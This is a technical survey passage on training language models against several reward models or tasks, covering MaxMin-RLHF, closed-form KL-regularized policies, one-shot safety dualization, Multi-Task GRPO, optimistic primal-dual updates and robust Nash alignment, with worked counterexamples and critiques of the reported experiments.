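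When the adversary's problem isn't concave, Liu and colleagues use a different algorithm, which takes a lookahead step and pulls both players toward a recent anchor point. Its proof relies on the Minty condition, which requires a solution that the players' joint gradient step never points away from, whatever their current choices. The two-action game with payoff 1.5 + 6xy just satisfies this condition, since its gradient steps are always at right angles to the direction of the saddle point. The one-parameter policy class violates it, because the only candidate solution is θ = 0 with equal weights, and at equal weights the learner's gradient points away from zero for every other θ. Since the condition fails in such a small class, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a large network. Even when it holds, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point.

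Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 70 million parameters for helpfulness under a safety constraint, and report that the training objective converged as their theory predicts. Convergence does not by itself show that the learned policy is good, because the policy stuck on a_1 would also produce a flat training curve.

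## Training language models against several reward models

For a language model, the state is a prompt x and the action is a whole response y. The episode ends with the response, so discounting has no effect, and V_k(π) is the average of r_k(x,y) over prompts and responses. Each reward function scores responses for one group of people or one type of task.

Developers usually start from a reference model π_ref, which can already follow instructions, and penalize the policy for moving away from it. Without this penalty, the policy tends to exploit errors in the reward functions. The max-min objective becomes

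maximize over π the minimum over k of V_k(π) − τ KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL(π‖π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over prompts. If the reference is uniform, the penalty is the earlier entropy bonus with a constant subtracted, so τ has the same meaning as before. With one action per episode, V_k is linear in the response probabilities. The order of moves therefore makes no difference, provided the policy can be any distribution over responses.

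### MaxMin-RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. The usual Bradley-Terry model assumes that an annotator prefers y to y' with probability

exp(r(x,y)) / ( exp(r(x,y)) + exp(r(x,y')) ).

A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns an average preference. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer y and 20% prefer y'. The model then scores y higher by log 4. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the best policy produces y 4^10 (about a million) times as often as y', so the minority almost never gets the response it prefers.

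In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this. They give a lower bound on how far a policy trained on pooled preferences falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound is larger for groups with unusual preferences and for groups that make up a small share of the data.

Their remedy has two stages. An expectation-maximization algorithm first infers the groups, by repeating two steps:

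- It assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices.
- It refits each reward model to the annotators assigned to it.

The algorithm then trains the policy against the resulting reward models. In each round, it finds the group with the lowest return and makes one PPO update on that group's reward, with the reference penalty. Selecting this group is the jump to the worst return. The algorithm outputs the final policy.

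In a small test, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews for an 80% majority that wanted positive sentiment and a 20% minority that wanted brevity. Training with the single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. But the two goals barely conflict, because a short review can also be positive.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the annotators. Each of three datasets had two groups with different preferences. Expectation-maximization sorted all the users into the correct groups after four iterations. When Chakraborty and colleagues instead fitted a single reward model, its accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, below chance, as they changed the ratio of the groups from 1:1 to 10:1.

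The table shows how often, in percent, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B when judging by each group's preferences. In the last row, group B is the minority.

| Training | Dataset 1: A, B | Dataset 2: A, B | Dataset 3: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| Single reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
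| Single reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority is 10 to 15 points higher than the 10:1 model's. But its reward models appear to have been trained on evenly mixed groups, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF improves the lowest win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. These smaller gains could be due to chance, because the evaluation used only 50 prompts and each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

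A later paper, *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025), criticizes the method as expensive, because it requires training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning, and unstable, because the objectives compete.

### The best policy in closed form

Much of this cost is avoidable in principle, because the reference penalty gives the learner's problem an explicit solution. For fixed weights w, the learner maximizes the average of

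r_w(x,y) − τ log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The best policy is

π_w(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r_w(x,y)/τ ) / Z_w(x),

where Z_w(x), the partition function, is the average of exp(r_w(x,y)/τ) over responses from the reference model. Substituting π_w into the expression above gives τ log Z_w(x), whichever response the policy chose. The dual function is therefore

g(w) = τ E_x[ log Z_w(x) ].

This formula involves only the reference model's responses, so the adversary can evaluate g without training a policy. The gradient of g is still the vector of returns V_k(π_w), which the adversary can estimate by weighting each stored response in proportion to exp(r_w(x,y)/τ). As with the entropy bonus, the optimal w determines the policy.

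In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use this formula for constrained problems, in which a model should be as helpful as possible while improving its safety score by a set margin. They score a fixed set of reference responses once, find the optimal multiplier by projected gradient descent on those scores, and then train the language model once on the combined reward. With 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the predicted safety gains were close to those of the trained models.

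The number of responses per prompt mattered more than the number of prompts. The multiplier was stable with about 600 prompts but too large with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for demanding safety margins. Such margins depend on responses that the reference model rarely gives. If a type of response has a probability of one in a thousand, 128 samples miss it 88% of the time.

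The method also never checks the multiplier against the trained model. Li and colleagues object that a real network may not be able to reach the closed-form policy. The returns would then differ from the predicted ones, and nothing would correct the weights.

### Do the optimal weights fall on a single reward model?

Huang and colleagues note that max-min alignment fits a general form of their two-stage method, in which an index selects the reward model and a saddle point exists. If the index covers only the K separate reward models and not their weighted combinations, the first stage consists of computing g with all the weight on each reward model in turn and choosing the one with the lowest value. One then trains on that reward model alone. This works only if the optimal solution puts all the weight on a single reward model.

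A counterexample needs one prompt and two responses with reward pairs (3,0) and (0,3). With a uniform reference,

g(w) = τ log( (exp(3w_1/τ) + exp(3w_2/τ))/2 ).

This function is convex and symmetric in w_1 and w_2, so its minimum is at (1/2, 1/2), where it equals 1.5. The max-min policy is the reference policy, with returns of (1.5, 1.5). For τ = 1, putting all the weight on either reward model gives g = 2.36. If the shortcut picks the first model, the trained policy chooses the first response 95% of the time and has returns of (2.86, 0.14), so training lowers the worst return from 1.5 to 0.14.

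The gradient of g shows when the shortcut does work. Let π_k be the best policy for reward model k alone. If all the weight is on k, moving a little of it to j changes g at the rate V_j(π_k) − V_k(π_k). Since g is convex, putting all the weight on k is optimal exactly when none of these rates is negative. The shortcut therefore works when, under the best policy for some reward model k, no other reward model has a lower return than k.

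For instance, suppose the two responses have reward pairs (2,3) and (1,0), again with a uniform reference and τ = 1. The best policy for the first reward model has a return of 1.73 under that model and 2.19 under the second. Because the first return is lower, the first reward model gets all the weight, even though the second gives the lower score to the second response. Checking the condition requires training at most K policies, or reweighting the stored scores at most K times.

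### Reward models without a common zero

Whether the shortcut holds can depend on an arbitrary constant. The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to all of a reward model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged. In the counterexample, adding 5 to the second reward model's scores gives the pairs (3,5) and (0,8). The best policy for the first reward model now has returns of (2.86, 5.14), and all the weight belongs on that model, so the second group loses all its influence even though nobody's preferences have changed.

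Huang and colleagues avoid this in constrained problems by measuring improvement over the reference model, which cancels any such constant. One could do the same for max-min problems. In the counterexample, doing so restores the weights (1/2, 1/2) whatever constant one adds.

Wang and colleagues subtract τ log Z_k(x) from reward k instead, where Z_k is the partition function for that reward model alone. The penalized return then equals −τ KL(π‖π_k). The max-min policy for these normalized rewards is thus the one whose largest divergence from the K single-reward policies is smallest. It is a geometric average of those policies:

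π(y|x) proportional to Π_k π_k(y|x)^(w_k).

The optimal weights minimize the expected logarithm of the sum of this product over responses. That logarithm is zero when all the weight is on one policy and, by Hölder's inequality, negative for any mixture of policies that differ. So with this normalization, a single reward model never gets all the weight unless all the policies agree.

A drawback of the normalization is that it prioritizes large divergences instead of low returns. A group with strong preferences has a policy far from the others, so it influences the solution more than a group with mild preferences.

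In a test with two objectives, the weights settled at 0.386 for positive sentiment and 0.614 for brevity. In a second test, the goal was for Qwen 2.5-7B to give helpful, harmless and humorous answers. With τ = 0.1, the humor policy got almost no weight, because the harmless policy's answers already scored well on humor. The table shows the lowest of the three win rates against the reference model, in percent.

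| Method | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric average with learned weights | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Equal average of the models' parameters | 44.8 | 50.0 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 46.1 |

MaxMin-RLHF did worst at both settings, and on helpfulness it lost to the reference model more often than it won. It trained on three ready-made reward models, while the other methods combined policies trained directly on preference data, so this result doesn't prove that its algorithm is worse. The geometric average needs all K models in memory to generate a response.

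### Why the GRPO loss cannot guide the adversary

Math problems and puzzles have answers that a program can check, so they need no reward model. A common training method for them is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses with rewards R_1 to R_G, and response i gets the advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

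The group's mean replaces the critic, and the update then resembles PPO.

*Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to several tasks by adding an adversary that gives more weight to the tasks on which the model does worst. Similar methods in supervised learning raise the weight of tasks with a high loss, but the GRPO loss doesn't measure performance, because it can be zero whether every response is right or every response is wrong.

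The problem extends beyond these two cases. Before the policy changes, the GRPO objective (apart from the reference penalty) is the average of the advantages, which is always zero. If two of eight responses are correct, their advantages are 1.73 each and those of the other six are −0.58 each, which add up to zero. The sum is also zero if six are correct. Ramesh and colleagues therefore give the adversary the average reward on each task and use the GRPO loss only to update the policy.

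### How one task takes over

Their basic adversary stores a number ξ_k for each task and sets w_k proportional to exp(ξ_k). It then takes a gradient step:

ξ_k ← ξ_k − η_w w_k ( V_k − Σ_j w_j V_j ).

In a run with three tasks, the weight on the worst task quickly rose toward one and stayed there until another task became worse. Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, got almost no weight after the early steps. This happens because the adversary's best response under the max-min objective is always to put all the weight on the task with the lowest return.

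The factor w_k, which the multiplicative update lacks, also slows recovery. Suppose two tasks have weights of 0.99 and 0.01 and accuracies of 0.6 and 0.3. The second task needs more weight, but the gap between ξ_1 and ξ_2 closes about 50 times more slowly than under the multiplicative update with the same step size. The experiments used the AdamW optimizer, which offsets part of this slowdown by rescaling each step by the recent size of the gradient.

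Ramesh and colleagues relax the objective by maximizing the average return while keeping all the returns within ε of each other. Their Lagrangian argument turns this into the max-min problem

maximize over π the minimum over w of Σ_k w_k V_k(π) + (ε/2) Σ_k |w_k − 1/K|.

The adversary now pays for moving away from equal weights. It pays to take a task's share of 1/K and give it to the worst task only if their returns differ by more than ε. The learner's objective is therefore the average over tasks of

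min( V_k, lowest return + ε ).

With accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the first task's accuracy counts as 0.7, and the tasks get weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Setting ε to zero gives the minimum, and a large ε gives the average.

### Rewarding improvement as well as accuracy

The final algorithm, MT-GRPO, doesn't solve this relaxed problem directly. It keeps the update for ξ_k but replaces each V_k with

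I_k + α V_k,

where I_k is the change in task k's GRPO objective over the latest policy update and α is a positive coefficient. Since that objective was zero before the update, I_k measures how far the update shifted probability toward the better responses in each group. A task that is weak but improving quickly gets less weight than one that is equally weak and stuck. The term αV_k is still necessary because a solved task doesn't improve either.

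The combination comes from a game over a single policy step, in which the learner chooses the direction that most helps the tasks the adversary selects. To first order, the adversary minimizes

½ ‖ Σ_k w_k ∇V_k ‖² + α Σ_k w_k V_k,

with the GRPO gradients in place of ∇V_k. The squared term is convex in the weights, so the best choice often spreads the weight over several tasks. A large α brings back strict worst-task weighting. The derivation covers one step at a time and doesn't show that a whole training run converges.

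### Making the weights count

MT-GRPO uses the weights as sampling probabilities, as DRATS does. But a prompt contributes no gradient if all its responses get the same reward. Such prompts are more common in some tasks than in others, and they are frequent in ARC, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from three examples. When Ramesh and colleagues used adaptive weights alone, ARC had an average weight of about 0.80 but made up only about 45% of the prompts that contributed a gradient.

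Their sampler therefore fixes the number of useful prompts for each task in advance. It generates responses, discards prompts that give no gradient, and samples again until it fills each task's quota or reaches the limit on attempts. It also generates extra prompts for tasks with a high discard rate. This makes each training step about 10% slower than in DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards the same prompts but ignores task proportions.

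The main comparison trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown, ARC and Zebra, a set of logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy after 80 hours, in percent.

| Method | Worst task | Average | Hours until worst task reached 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5 | 53.7 | not reached |
| DAPO | 43.2 | 59.4 | 98.0 |
| MT-GRPO, α = 0.2 | 53.6 | 60.6 | 38.6 |

The ablation suggests that much of the gain comes from the sampler. With equal weights, the sampler alone reached 54.6% on the worst task and 68.9% on average, compared with 52.6% and 65.2% for DAPO. Adaptive weights alone reached 41.9% on the worst task and averaged 43.9%, below plain GRPO's average of 52.0%. The sampler and adaptive weights together, with α = 0.25, reached 58.8% on the worst task.

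Adaptive weights thus added about 4 points to the sampler's result. That gain may be within the noise, since GRPO's worst-task accuracy differs by about as much between the ablation (30.3%) and the table (34.5%), apparently at the same stage of training.

MT-GRPO also beat GRPO and DAPO on the worst task in two other task sets. With easy, medium and hard versions of the three puzzles, MT-GRPO with α = 1.2 reached 46.3% on the worst of the nine tasks, about 16 points above GRPO and 6 above DAPO. Raising α increased worst-task accuracy but lowered the average. Training on the three puzzle families one after another reached at most 41.1%, and the model partly forgot the earlier families. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a mix of math, ARC and science questions, worst-task accuracy was 37.6% for MT-GRPO with α = 0.2, 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

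Ramesh and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, shrinking every ξ_k toward zero to make the weights more equal. In the three-task test, strong shrinkage matched MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy and had a higher average. With nine tasks, the same strength gave lower worst-task accuracy than DAPO, while weaker shrinkage beat the baselines but not MT-GRPO. The right strength evidently depends on the tasks, as it did with weight entropy.

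### Optimistic updates for safe alignment

Li and colleagues apply optimistic steps to constrained alignment, where a multiplier λ_j enforces each safety requirement. Like OPG-PD, their method keeps a trial version of the policy and the multipliers alongside the actual ones. Every round has four updates:

1. The trial policy takes a step from the actual policy, using the previous round's trial multipliers.
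2. The trial multipliers take a step from the actual multipliers, using the returns of the previous trial policy.
3. The actual policy takes its step using the new trial multipliers.
4. The actual multipliers take their step using the returns of the new trial policy.

If the policy can be any distribution over responses, each policy step has a closed form. With π̂ for the actual policy, η for the policy's step size and r_λ for the reward combined with the multipliers, the new policy is proportional to

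[ π̂(y|x) π_ref(y|x)^(ητ) exp( η r_λ(x,y) ) ]^(1/(1+ητ)).

For this case, Li and colleagues prove that the actual policy and multipliers converge geometrically to the saddle point. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some policy strictly exceeds every threshold, and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. The multipliers need no penalty of their own, so the only bias in the solution comes from the reference penalty.

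When the policy is a network, natural policy gradient steps replace the closed form. The trial policy only has to generate responses, so the method never computes gradients for it. In this case, the theorem guarantees geometric convergence only to a neighborhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in the updates and on the smallest probability of any response. That probability is tiny for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of one half, the response has a probability of about 10^-30.

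The theorem also assumes that some policy in the class strictly satisfies the constraints. This assumption doesn't guarantee a saddle point, as the earlier example of the one-parameter class shows.

The first experiment adds a reference penalty to the two-armed bandit described earlier. With τ = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the optimistic method converged, while the ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating.

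In the larger test, Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B for helpfulness under a safety constraint, using about 27,000 prompts. They updated the policy with ordinary PPO and extrapolated only the multiplier's gradient. The optimistic version satisfied the safety constraint and scored higher than the ordinary version on both helpfulness and safety in the final evaluation.

These experiments are limited evidence for the four-update method, because they used step sizes deliberately chosen to destabilize the ordinary method and evaluated the models with the same reward models used in training. Extrapolating only one side's gradient is also less stabilizing than extrapolating both. In the two-action game with simultaneous steps of h = 0.05, extrapolating only the adversary's gradient reduces the growth of the squared distance from 9% to about 1% a round but doesn't reverse it. In language model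 training, the reference penalty can provide the remaining damping.

### When the preferences are uncertain

People may prefer y_1 to y_2, y_2 to y_3 and y_3 to y_1, but no reward model can assign scores that express all three preferences. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) instead use the probability that one response beats another. Their policy maximizes its win rate against the strongest competing policy under the worst preferences within distance ρ of the estimated ones.

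The method has four players, all of which take optimistic mirror steps. The main policy and a multiplier on the distance limit maximize the payoff, while the competing policy and the preference probabilities minimize it. For a finite set of responses, the average of the main policies over T rounds is within two error terms of the robust optimum: one of order 1/√T, and a bias that is at least ρ/(4τ) unless a further condition holds. With ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05, as in one of the paper's experiments, ρ/(4τ) is 1, so the bound does not constrain a win rate, which always lies between 0 and 1.

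The test results were better than the bound suggests, although Ahmed and colleagues state that the tests don't verify the guarantees. In small games with three responses, robust training with ρ = 0.2 closed 96% of the gap between a non-robust method and the robust optimum. They also trained a language model to summarize text, using a sampled version of the algorithm, and had three other models judge the summaries. Against the non-robust model's summaries, the robust model's won 58% to 73% of the time in five of six comparisons and 49% in the sixth.
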